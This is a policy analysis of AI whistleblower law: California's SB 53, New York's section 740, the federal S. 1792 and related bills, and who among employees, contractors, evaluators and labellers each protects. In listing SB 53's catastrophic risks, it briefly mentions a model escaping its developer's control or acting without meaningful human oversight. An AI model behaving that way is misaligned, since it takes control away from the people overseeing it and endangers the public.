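| Text | Who could report a danger that broke no law | How large the danger had to be |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024 | Employees, and contractors and advisers who dealt with critical risks | An unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparably grave harm |
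| SB 53, July 2025 | Employees and contractors, with a ban on gagging outside evaluators | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| SB 53, 2 September 2025 | Employees and contractors | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025 | Only employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |

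Not all the changes favoured developers. The casualty threshold fell from 100 to 50 while the bill was in the Assembly, although fewer people could use the lower threshold.

### What each employee may report

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, which are developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million face stricter rules. The law gives different rights to two groups of employees.

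Every employee may report a violation of the Act. This right comes from section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, the general law on reports of illegal conduct, which SB 53 expressly leaves in place, as the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows. The Act forbids a developer to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It also requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks and all frontier developers to report serious incidents within 15 days. An accountant or a designer who learned that the company had lied about a test for dangerous abilities could therefore report it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* regards this as an important gain, because employees had never before had a protected way to correct such statements. (The institute is usually known as LawAI.)

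This right depends partly on what a developer has promised, so employees of a company with a vague safety framework have less to report. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Whistleblower Protections Comments*, similarly warned Newsom's experts that if the law protected reports of danger only when a company had violated its own policies, companies would have a reason to adopt weaker ones.

Only a "covered employee" may report a catastrophic risk when nobody has broken a law. The Act defines this as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The report must concern a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk has to be foreseeable, and it has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must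 also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

If tests showed that a model could help build biological weapons, a member of the developer's safety team would now be protected for warning the attorney general, even if no rule forbade the model's release. A salesperson at the company who saw the same results would be protected only if the company had also broken the law, for instance by publishing a false account of the results. A freelancer who had run the tests would have no rights under SB 53 unless a court decided that the freelancer was legally an employee.

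The Act can protect an employee's warning about a harm that has not happened yet. The Public Press seems to misread it when it reports that most warnings are protected only after someone has been hurt. Three of the four types of "critical safety incident" require actual harm, but that term determines which employees qualify and what the developer must report to the state.

The more serious difficulty is estimating how large the harm would be. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that supported an early draft, told the Public Press that an employee would need "a crystal ball". This overstates the problem a little, because the Act requires only reasonable cause to believe in the danger, not proof. But this part of the Act doesn't protect a tester who expects a fault to kill 30 people or, as the Institute for Law & AI points out, one who expects hundreds of deaths in separate incidents.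 The institute also notes that the definition excludes cyberattacks directed by a human, however large.

It is also uncertain who counts as a covered employee. One type of critical incident is the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, so anyone in information security could claim to be responsible for addressing that risk. A court might instead limit the term to a small team that studies catastrophic risks.

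### Where reports go, and what retaliation costs

Covered employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. They may also use the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) finds it unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. The Act does not protect reports to the press.

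A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel for covered employees, send a monthly update to anyone who makes a report, and pass the reports to its officers and directors every quarter. It may open the channel to contractors but does not have to.

The government may not be ready for these reports. Ganz and Koch cite a survey by Koch's organisation in which no responding employee of a leading AI company was confident that officials would understand their concerns and act on them. People who contact a whistleblower charity may be more worried than their colleagues, but California's expertise does seem limited, since the attorney general's office was hiring its first AI expert when Ganz and Koch wrote. From January 2027, the office must publish yearly figures on the reports it reviews, so there is no official count yet.

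A company that retaliates faces a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation under section 1102.5. Other violations of SB 53 can cost a large developer up to $1 million each. The smallest companies that count as large have $500 million in annual revenue, of which $10,000 is 0.002%.

A lawsuit by the employee is a greater threat. The contributing-factor test applies, as it does under Sarbanes-Oxley. A judge can order the developer to stop retaliating while the case is under way, and must consider whether refusing the order would frighten other employees. An appeal does not suspend the order. Luskin objects that the Act does not mention back pay or damages and leaves arbitration agreements in force. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm that represents employers, assumes in *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* that employees can claim damages.

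SB 53 also treats NDAs better than section 1102.5 does. The older section forbids only a "rule, regulation, or policy" against whistleblowing, which may not cover an individually signed agreement. SB 53 adds the word "contract", but only for covered employees. The new law would make OpenAI's old exit terms unlawful if they stopped such an employee from reporting to the authorities. A developer could still ask that employee not to criticise it in public.

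### When a contractor is legally an employee

The removal of contractors from SB 53 may matter less than it seems, because California often treats people as employees whatever their contracts say. Under the state's "ABC test", which has applied to the whole Labor Code since 2020, a company that calls someone an independent contractor must prove all of the following:

- A. The worker is free from the company's control and direction.
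- B. The work is outside the usual course of the company's business.
- C. The worker customarily runs an independent business of the same kind.

Suppose a developer in San Francisco pays a freelancer by the hour for six months to check whether its model will help with biological weapons. The freelancer follows the developer's plan and has no other clients. The developer would probably fail all three parts of the test. Part B would be especially hard to meet because SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they assess such risks, which makes testing plainly part of their business. If the freelancer is an employee, the job also fits the definition of a covered employee, which would give the freelancer more protection than most of the developer's permanent staff.

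Ganz and Koch write that a good lawyer could argue that SB 53 covers certain contractors. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this argument could work for people with long-term, full-time contracts at one company. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers to check that their contractors and service providers follow the Act, because California defines "employee" broadly and can hold two companies responsible as joint employers.

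Joint employment could help someone on a data vendor's payroll if the developer controls their hours and daily work. It is less likely to help if the vendor supervises its own staff and only delivers finished labels to the developer.

The ABC test has many exceptions. One covers genuine dealings between businesses, so a tester with a registered company and several clients may remain a contractor. Another covers people who give feedback on products or services to a "data aggregator", a business that collects such opinions. A labelling platform might claim that this describes people who rate a chatbot's answers. It would have to show that the raters control the content of their feedback, use independent judgement, earn at least the minimum wage and can refuse requests without a penalty. Platforms that give raters detailed instructions or punish them for declining tasks would find this difficult.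 Where an exception applies, courts use an older test that depends mainly on how much the company controls the work.

Even a strong claim to be an employee is of limited use to a freelancer deciding whether to report, because they would learn whether it holds only after losing the work and going to court. There, the developer could quote the committee's statement that red-teamers are not protected. The freelancer could reply that the committee meant real contractors, not misclassified employees. A judge might well agree, but few people would risk their income on it.

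Employees of a California data vendor do not have this problem, because Section 1102.5 protects them from retaliation by their own employer. In *McVeigh v. Recology San Francisco* (2013), a state appeals court held that the reported wrongdoing need not be the employer's. A vendor's employee who told the attorney general that a developer had lied about its tests would therefore have a claim if the vendor dismissed them for it. If the developer cancelled the vendor's contract in response, the employee would have no clear claim against the developer.

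### The case for leaving contractors out

Nobody has said publicly who asked for contractors to be removed. Wiener told the Public Press that he could not remember the details of the final amendments, and his office did not answer questions about who had been involved. He had discussed the bill with the trade group TechNet, and Anthropic had provided what his office called technical assistance, but neither fact shows who wanted the change.

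Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, explained that AI companies feared for their trade secrets and did not want whistleblowers to drag them into public or private disputes. In Gandhi's view, the more people the law protected, the more might use it unfairly.

The fear is reasonable, because freelancers may work for several competing developers. But the Act already limits the danger by protecting only reports made to the government or within the company. Whistleblowers' reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and officials must strongly consider trade secrets before sharing a report with another agency. The earlier drafts would not have protected a contractor who gave secrets to a competitor or a newspaper either.

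The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups raised a different objection in July. They argued that if SB 53 defined contractors as employees, courts might later treat them as employees for other purposes, such as overtime pay. The groups proposed protecting a "covered person" instead, defined to include both employees and contractors. This would have met the objection while keeping contractors protected. Congress did something similar for truck drivers in 1982.

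Another reason for a narrow law is that specialists make better-informed reports. The Institute for Law & AI counts this as an advantage of SB 53, since the people responsible for handling critical incidents are also best placed to judge them. This is a fair reason to treat a safety researcher differently from a salesperson, but not to exclude outside testers, whom developers hire for the same expertise.

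In September the business groups opposed any special whistleblower rule for the AI industry. They argued that existing laws draw a clear line at illegal conduct, while researchers may honestly disagree about what is dangerous. They also wrote that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects reports of dangers to public health, but its whistleblower section covers fraud. Their point about disagreement is stronger, although the reasonable-belief standard exists partly to deal with it. Bullock and Arnold, by contrast, argue that a new law for AI would be largely redundant unless it also covered dangers, because Section 1102.5 already protects reports of illegal conduct.

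The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers in the technology industry, called the narrowing "concerning" and favours the widest possible definition. The Public Press concluded that SB 53 protects fewer people than the laws for aviation, cars and railways. That is broadly right, but those laws mostly protect contractors' employees and not the self-employed. Keeping freelancers in SB 53 would therefore have gone beyond most of those laws.

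### New York's general law and the RAISE Act

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law has covered contractors in every industry since January 2022. Its definition of "employee" includes former employees, as well as independent contractors who work to further an employer's business and are not employers themselves. It protects people who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", and it sets no minimum number of deaths for such a danger. It could therefore protect a freelance tester in New York who warned a public agency that a model could help to build a biological weapon, without the tester having to show that anyone had broken a law.

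The person must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public agency. Exceptions include an imminent and serious danger to the public and a reasonable fear that the employer will destroy evidence. Remedies include reinstatement, lost pay, a civil penalty of up to $10,000 and, if the employer acted wilfully, punitive damages.

Section 740 may not protect someone who works for a data vendor and reports the developer, because the illegal or dangerous practice must be the employer's own. A freelancer whom the developer hires directly can meet that condition.

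An earlier version of New York's AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, protected whistleblowers who were employees or contractors, with a penalty of $10,000 per violation, according to the California Assembly committee's September 2025 comparison of the two states' bills. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the bill with language taken almost entirely from SB 53. After negotiating with the bill's sponsors, she signed a version in December 2025 that leaves whistleblower protection to section 740, according to the Public Press. Contractors lost little from this change, and they would have been worse off if New York had copied California's clause. President Trump has ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but a general employment law like section 740 is a less obvious target.

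The table compares the two states for the four American workers among the six introduced at the start.

| Worker and report | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Freelance tester whom a developer hires directly; the developer published a better result than the tester recorded | Yes, if the ABC test makes the tester an employee and the false result concerns catastrophic risk | Yes, if the false result breaks a law or hides a specific danger |
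| Employee of an outside evaluator with no paid contract; the developer concealed a dangerous ability | Yes against the evaluator, but probably not against the developer | Doubtful, because the concealment is not the evaluator's own practice |
| Employee of a data vendor; clients' files are on an open server | Yes against the vendor, if the poor security breaks a data-protection law | Yes against the vendor, on the same condition or if there is a specific danger to the public |
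| Freelancer on a labelling platform; others pass off a chatbot's answers as their own | Only if the freelancer is legally an employee and the fake labels break a law | Only if the platform is responsible and the fake labels break a law or create a specific danger |

New York's law is better for the two freelancers, while California's is better for the evaluator's employee. Neither law is likely to help the workers in Nairobi and the Philippines. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California's law protects only people whose employment contracts come under California law.

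### Other states

Several other proposals would have filled some of these gaps. Bullock and Arnold list 2025 AI whistleblower bills in Colorado and Illinois. Colorado's bill would have protected reports of a substantial risk to public safety or security even if the developer had broken no law. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, California's AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and, in certain cases, protection for registered auditors' employees. Such a law could help an evaluation firm's employees, but a freelance red-teamer would still have to rely on the ABC test.

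It is not known whether any state AI law passed in 2026 protects contractors. General whistleblower laws can protect them without mentioning AI. In *D'Annunzio v. Prudential* (2007), New Jersey's Supreme Court allowed a chiropractor who reviewed insurance claims as an independent contractor to use the state's whistleblower statute. The court looked at how much control the company had over his work, how much he depended on it for income, and how closely his job was tied to its business. Under that test, a full-time red-teamer would have a good case, but a labeller who takes a few tasks a week from several platforms would have a weak one.

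## Bills in Congress to protect AI whistleblowers, 2025 to 2026

Congress has been considering the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which would forbid retaliation against employees and independent contractors in the American AI industry, whatever the size of the company or the model. It would cover the freelance testers whom California left out of SB 53. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the Senate version, S. 1792, on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The House version is H.R. 3460. In a June 2025 statement from the Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the sponsors say that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage AI workers from going to the government.

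The bill would clearly help a freelancer against the company that pays them, but it would do much less to stop a developer from retaliating against someone on another firm's payroll.

### What a worker could report

S. 1792 would protect reports about any of the following:

- a violation of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI;
- a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
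- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology.

The federal violations covered by S. 1792 could include fraud against a customer. If a data vendor emails a developer invoices for hours nobody worked, that is probably wire fraud, and it happens during the development of AI, so an employee who reported it could claim protection. Leo Gibney lost a similar case under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act because the alleged victim was the customer and not the shareholders, but S. 1792 has no such limit. A freelancer who reported that others were selling a chatbot's answers as their own judgement could make the same argument.

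The bill would not protect people for reporting violations of state law alone. A tester who reported that a developer had broken SB 53 by lying about catastrophic risk would also have to point to a federal offence or an unaddressed danger. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, propose covering violations of state AI laws too, since states have passed more of these laws than Congress has. Their paper is a set of proposed amendments from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a research group. Both organisations support the bill.

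The security category mainly covers the theft of models. An employee's report that a vendor left clients' files on an open server would qualify if the files could help someone obtain an advanced model. Training data alone might not be enough, but the employee could still argue that the vendor was breaking federal law, because the Federal Trade Commission has long treated careless data security as an unfair business practice.

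Reports of danger cause the most difficulty under S. 1792. The employee in LawAI's biological-weapons example could qualify for protection only if the warning concerned the company's failure to respond appropriately to the danger. Gitau and colleagues find no precedent for this condition in federal whistleblower law. They expect companies to argue that any response, however superficial, means the condition was not met.

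Gitau and colleagues overstate the problem slightly when they write that a whistleblower would have to establish both the danger and the company's inadequate response. A reasonable belief in both would be enough. Even so, requiring an inadequate response could exclude a very useful kind of report. If a freelance tester discovers a danger and tells a manager the same day, the company has not yet failed to respond. On a strict reading, the bill would not protect this first warning, and a freelancer whose contract then ended might never learn what the company did. Gitau and colleagues would delete the requirement and keep the "substantial and specific danger" standard, which has applied to federal employees for decades. That standard already excludes vague fears, so companies would lose little.

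Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes the test as good faith. The bill's test is somewhat stricter, because a worker who sincerely holds a belief without good grounds would not meet it.

The bill protects reports to regulators, law-enforcement agencies, the attorney general, and members or committees of Congress. It also protects reports to a supervisor, or to someone else at the worker's employer with authority to address the problem. It does not protect reports to the press, and it does not clearly protect a vendor's employee who reports a concern directly to the developer. The second gap is serious for people in a chain of contracts, because often only the developer can fix the problem.

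### Who counts as the employer

A "covered individual" under S. 1792 includes current and former employees and current and former independent contractors. An "employer" is any person or company in commerce that "pays any compensation to a covered individual" in exchange for work provided to it. A freelance tester whom a developer hires directly is a covered individual, and the developer is their employer, whether or not the tester would count as an employee under California's ABC test or any other. An unpaid tester has no employer under the bill because nobody pays them.

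Labelling platforms could dispute the definition, which assumes that the company that pays for the work also receives it. A platform that presents itself as a marketplace might argue that its freelancers provide their work to the client and that it only passes on the money. The client could reply that it paid the platform, not the freelancer. A court would probably reject at least one of these arguments, at least where the platform assigns the tasks and sets the pay, but a few words in the bill about payment through intermediaries would avoid the dispute.

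An employee of a data vendor would have a claim against the vendor. Whether she would also have one against the developer depends on an ambiguity like the one in *Lawson v. FMR*. The bill provides that "no employer" may retaliate against "a covered individual", without specifying whether the individual must work for that employer. A developer is an employer because it employs its own engineers, and the vendor's employee is a covered individual because the vendor employs her. Read literally, the ban could therefore cover retaliation by the developer against her.

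The bill's wording gives some support to this reading. It bans "indirect" retaliation and blacklisting, and companies usually blacklist someone to stop other companies from hiring them. In 1973 an appeals court in Washington, D.C., relied on similar wording in federal discrimination law to let a private nurse sue a hospital that did not employ him but controlled his access to patients. Other courts have been less willing to allow such claims.

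The narrower reading is still more likely to prevail. In *Lawson*, the Supreme Court read the ban on retaliation by contractors as protecting their own employees. The remedies in S. 1792, such as reinstatement and back pay, also imply that the defendant is the company the whistleblower worked for. Under this reading, the developer could end the vendor's contract or demand the worker's removal without breaking this law.

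A vendor's employee might tell a federal agency that the developer is breaking the law, and the developer might find out and ask the vendor to remove her. If the vendor knows why and dismisses her, she has a good claim against the vendor, which cannot easily defend itself by citing the developer's request. If the developer gives no reason and the vendor does not know about her report, the vendor can argue that it did not retaliate, and she may have no claim against anyone. The same is true if the developer cancels the contract and the vendor dismisses the whole team for lack of work.

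### Work outside the United States

S. 1792 does not mention work abroad, and a court would be very unlikely to apply it to an outsourcing firm's employee in Nairobi or a freelancer in the Philippines, given *Daramola v. Oracle* and a 1991 Supreme Court ruling. The bill applies to anyone engaged in "commerce", which sounds broad enough to include a Californian developer's suppliers in Kenya, but the Supreme Court held in 1991 that similarly broad language did not extend a ban on job discrimination to an American who worked in Saudi Arabia.

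Congress responded to the 1991 decision within months by extending the discrimination law to American citizens working abroad for American companies. It could add a sentence to S. 1792 to cover workers abroad too, but a rule limited to citizens would exclude almost all of the AI industry's foreign data workers.

### Complaints, back pay and arbitration

A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days, the worker could sue in federal court and ask for a jury trial. The bill adopts the complaint procedure of AIR21, the aviation law, including its contributing-factor test.

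Under the bill, a worker must complain to the department before suing, and AIR21 allows only 90 days to do so. The deadlines that Gitau and colleagues list apply to the lawsuit: six years from the retaliation, or three from discovering the facts, with a limit of ten. A worker who relied on them could miss the 90-day deadline and lose the right to sue. Freelancers would be especially at risk, because when their tasks gradually stop arriving, they may need weeks to realise that the work is not coming back.

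Another advantage of AIR21 is that, if the department finds reasonable cause to believe the complaint, it can order the company to reinstate the worker while the case continues. Gitau and colleagues would add a power, modelled on California's, to seek court orders that could also stop other forms of retaliation.

A worker who wins would receive reinstatement, double back pay with interest, compensation for other losses, and legal costs. For a contractor, the main uncertainty is how much pay the company "otherwise owed". For example, a tester who earns $6,000 a month on monthly contracts might lose the work after making a report. If a court takes eight months to decide and accepts that the contracts would have continued, the back pay is $48,000, which doubles to $96,000. If the company persuades the court that it owed nothing after the last contract expired, the tester would receive no back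 pay for those months. The court could still award compensation for the lost opportunity, but the tester would have to prove what it was worth.

The bill would prevent companies from using a contract to remove any of these rights, and this ban explicitly covers conditions of work for independent contractors. An arbitration clause in a platform's terms would therefore not stop a freelancer from going to court.

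The bill's effect on NDAs is less certain. It protects only a "lawful act" of reporting and gives no immunity from trade-secret suits. The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act does not cover reports of dangers that break no law, so a company could argue that a tester who revealed trade secrets in such a report had not acted lawfully. Congress could prevent this by extending that immunity to every report the bill protects.

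The bill also does not prohibit companies from asking people to sign NDAs that scare them into silence. Gitau and colleagues propose adding such a ban, modelled on the SEC's Rule 21F-17.

### The gap for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators often have no paid contract when they test a model before its release. Their staff may discover that the developer has published only the favourable results, arranged a test to understate what the model can do, misled a regulator, or released a model despite the risks the evaluators reported.

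S. 1792 would protect these people from their own organisation, which has little reason to punish them. It would probably not protect them from the developer, which can withdraw access from everyone they work with. Gitau and colleagues propose closing this gap with several changes:

- The bill would protect anyone to whom an employer had given access to a non-public AI system, or related safety information, under a written agreement.
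- It would protect a "covered person" instead of a "covered individual", so an organisation could bring a claim.
- "Employer" would include any entity that can influence the person's work for the developer through a written contract, whether or not it pays them.
- Someone for whom the Labor Department is the wrong place to complain could sue directly in federal court.

The proposals cite *Lawson* and section 4712, the law for employees of federal contractors, as support. Both show that Congress and the courts accept protection for people outside the main company or agency. But they mainly let a contractor's employee sue the contractor, which S. 1792 already allows. Making the developer liable to another organisation's staff would go further, and the 1973 hospital case is a closer precedent for that.

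The change to the definition of "employer" would also help data vendors' staff. A developer that contracts with a vendor can influence the work of the people on the project, so it could no longer safely demand the removal of someone who had made a report.

The table shows how the bill and the proposed changes would affect the six imaginary workers.

| Worker | S. 1792 as introduced | With the July 2026 proposals |
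|---|---|---|
| Freelance tester whom a US developer hires directly | Yes, against the developer | Yes, and reports about state AI laws would also count |
| Employee of an outside evaluator with no paid contract | Yes against the evaluator, but probably not against the developer | Yes against both, if there is a written access agreement; the evaluator could also claim |
| Employee of a US data vendor | Yes against the vendor, but probably not against the developer | Yes against the vendor, and probably against the developer |
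| US freelancer on a labelling platform | Probably, against the platform | Probably, and possibly against the developer |
| Employee of an outsourcing firm in Nairobi | Very unlikely | Very unlikely, because the proposals add nothing on work abroad |
| Freelancer in the Philippines, two subcontracts away | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |

Other parts of the proposals would strengthen the law for everyone it covers. They would adopt the 90-day presumption of retaliation from California's SB 497. The Labor Department could fine an organisation up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation. For a developer with revenue of $5 billion, the maximum fine would be $50 million, compared with $10,000 under California's section 1102.5. Managers who knowingly retaliated could go to prison.

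### How far the proposals would reach

The wording about written agreements could cover far more people than evaluators. Business customers trying an unreleased model have usually accepted written terms, as have members of the public who click "agree" to join a trial. If a developer closed such a person's account for misuse soon after they complained to an agency, it might have to prove that it would have closed the account anyway. Most of these claims would fail, but each could be expensive to defend against. Congress could limit the clause to people who receive access in order to test, audit or help build a system.

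The same wording could also exclude people who deserve protection. It would not cover an evaluator with only an informal arrangement with a developer. A labeller who received training files from a subcontractor might struggle to show that the developer had given her access to anything.

Developers' stronger objection is that they give most outside evaluators access voluntarily. If accepting an evaluator brings a risk of lawsuits and large fines, some developers may accept fewer or offer agreements that expire after a few weeks. A court would also have to decide what to award an unpaid evaluator that lost its access, since there are no fees to repay and an order to restore access to a sensitive system could create security risks. The clause would work better alongside a legal duty to allow outside testing, because developers could not then avoid liability by refusing access altogether.

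Evaluators may also know the secrets of several competing companies. As with SB 53, the risk of exposing those secrets is small if the law protects only reports to the government or within the companies concerned. However, Gitau and colleagues would also protect some disclosures to the public, including those made when official channels had failed or would be futile, or when the danger was imminent and serious. Ganz and Koch, two of the paper's four authors, had advised American legislators against this in their earlier guide.

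The paper describes a right to go directly to the public as unprecedented in the United States. Most private-sector whistleblower laws lack such a right, but federal employees have one in some circumstances. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of an air marshal who had told a reporter about plans to remove marshals from certain flights. The proposals resemble the EU Whistleblower Directive but exclude only classified information. An evaluator could still reveal how to make a model help with a biological weapon, and that disclosure may be more dangerous than the concealment it exposed. A better rule might protect a public warning that the danger exists while requiring the evaluator to send technical details only to the government.

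### The Great American AI Act

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a House discussion draft dated 2 June, would protect whistleblowers and require audits. Its sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

The ban on retaliation in section 113 closely follows S. 1792. It refers to independent contractors' conditions of work and lets workers complain to the Labor Department. Unlike that bill, it does not list security vulnerabilities as a separate subject for reports. It also adds conduct that existing law protects for federal employees, who can report a substantial and specific danger even if no one has failed to respond to it, and can refuse an order to break the law. The protection for refusing orders could help a labeller whose supervisor told them to invent labels, if that order was illegal. But Congress wrote these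 rules for the civil service, and courts would have to work out how they apply to a private company.

The draft would do more for professional auditors than S. 1792. Developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and make the most computing-intensive models would have to undergo regular audits by government-licensed organisations. A developer could impose only narrow confidentiality rules to protect trade secrets, and the auditor would have to describe any significant limit on its access in its report. The reports would go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body. If an auditor decided that a developer's violation of the audit rules posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the auditor would have to inform the attorney general within seven days.

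These duties would solve part of the evaluator problem without relying on an individual to take a risk. An NDA could not lawfully prevent a legally required report, and a developer that withheld the necessary access could owe up to $1 million a day. The auditor would also be immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had audited.

An auditor could still lose a developer's business after an unwelcome report, because developers would have to obtain the audits themselves. These rules also would not help an unlicensed evaluator or a freelance tester. The audit section would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

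The draft also has a section on the "federalization" of state laws about the development of AI models. If that section displaced SB 53's rules on safety frameworks, employees could report fewer kinds of violations under state law. Contractors in California would lose less, because SB 53 does not name them.

The proposal was still a draft in August, when Sayidali, Ganz and Koch compared it with the Senate's proposals and preferred S. 1792 (*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026).

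### The amendment to the defence bill

S. 1792 has made little progress. The Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day Grassley introduced it, and nothing further had happened by June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons tried to advance the proposal through the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Congressional Record for 24 June lists their amendment as number 6115, one of more than 200 that senators filed that day.

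Sayidali and colleagues describe the amendment as "nearly identical" to S. 1792. They also write that it strengthens the federal approach by protecting contractors as well as employees, but S. 1792 already protects independent contractors. They make this point after a comparison with SB 53, so they may mean only that the amendment would cover more people than California's law. Unless the amendment's definitions contain an unreported change, it would leave the same gaps as S. 1792 for vendors' staff and outside evaluators.

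On 14 July, a Senate motion to limit debate on whether to take up the defence bill failed, with 50 votes in favour and 46 against; it needed 60 (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). The House passed its own version eight days later by 216 votes to 212. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's version, which suggests that the full Senate had not passed one. If so, the amendment probably never received a vote, and could become law only if negotiators added it to the final bill.

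The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, appears to result from those negotiations, because it provides for a joint explanatory statement. Its titles on procurement and research contain no section on whistleblowers. Its division for "other matters" could contain one, but it is unconfirmed whether any part of the bill protects AI whistleblowers. If none does, Grassley's proposal will lapse with this Congress in January, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

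## Proposals to pay for reports about AI, 2025 to 2026

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would compensate people who lost work over a report, but it would not pay for the report. Congress has gone further toward rewarding reports about AI chips than reports about AI models. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would reward people who expose chip smuggling. Researchers have also proposed rewards for reports about models, but those rewards would depend on fines that are often small and on rules that may not exist.

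### Rewards for exposing chip smuggling

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has very few people to enforce the restrictions. *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025) reports that in June 2025 a single officer was responsible for inspections across Southeast Asia and Australasia. Smugglers often use small resellers in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, so employees of resellers and data centres may know where the chips went long before BIS does.

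Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced their reward bill in April 2025. The Senate passed it unanimously (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*). The bill tracker wtfvote.us lists it as "held at the desk" in the House, meaning the House has received it but not sent it to a committee (*Stop Stealing our Chips Act*). In November, after a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia, lawmakers talked of adding tougher chip controls to the annual defence bill (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*). It is unconfirmed whether the reward programme is among them. The bill will lapse if the House does not act by 3 January 2027.

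Under the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, an informant whose original information leads to a fine could receive 10 to 30% of what the government collects. The informant does not have to be an American or an employee. The Bureau of Industry and Security would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if it was, to open an investigation. It would then update the informant at least every 90 days. These deadlines should help people who cannot wait years without news. However, the Commerce Secretary "may" pay an award but does not have to, and the bill sets no deadline for payment.

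Under the bill as introduced, a tip could earn a reward only if the penalty was more than $1 million, according to the *Issue Brief* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank where Grunewald works. The Senate removed that minimum, so a tip about a small reseller could also earn a reward.

The awards could be large because BIS can impose a civil fine of up to twice the value of an illegal deal. In early 2025, after an anonymous tip, Singapore arrested three people suspected of diverting AI servers worth $390 million. If BIS had imposed and collected the maximum fine of $780 million, the informant could have received $78 million to $234 million.

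Actual penalties are usually much smaller. IAPS puts the median yearly total for export violations since 2011 at $29 million. Even if informants' tips had led to every case in such a year, the informants would have shared only $2.9 million to $8.7 million. Many resellers also have no American assets and too little money to pay a large fine. Grunewald considers this the most serious uncertainty about the programme, because an informant gets nothing if BIS cannot collect.

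The bill's protection from retaliation is narrower than its reward. It bans an "employer" from discriminating against a whistleblower "in the terms and conditions of employment", which may not cover a self-employed technician who installs servers. It defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the Commerce Secretary, but also lists reports to an employer among the acts it protects. The Dodd-Frank Act had the same structure, and after *Digital Realty* a court would probably rule that someone who told only a manager is not a whistleblower. The bill also leaves arbitration agreements in force.

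### What 30 earlier whistleblowers had in common

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied whistleblowers in other fields for evidence on how to design a reward programme for AI. They drew 30 cases at random from lists compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and came from 15 industries. Beri and Baker used interviews, news reports and academic work to record 58 details of each case, including the whistleblower's rank, motives and treatment afterwards.

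When their sources did not settle a point, they gave a range, counting every unclear case as a no for the lower figure and as a yes for the upper one. They found that 57 to 67% of the whistleblowers, or 17 to 20 people, suffered retaliation. Between 20 and 30% lost their jobs unfairly, and at least 13% received death threats. Reporting damaged the careers of 43 to 57%.

At least 87% of the 30 whistleblowers had a moral motive and 27% had a financial one. Only four used a legal process that could have paid them, so these figures don't show that money matters little. Beri and Baker recommend rewards of 10 to 30% of the penalty, as at the SEC, or a higher share if penalties are too small for that to make up for losing a lucrative AI career. They would keep the reward below the penalty so that an informant and a company couldn't stage a violation and split the profit. They also suggest S visas,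 which the United States gives to some foreigners who help with criminal investigations. A visa might be worth more than an award to an informant who is unsafe in their home country.

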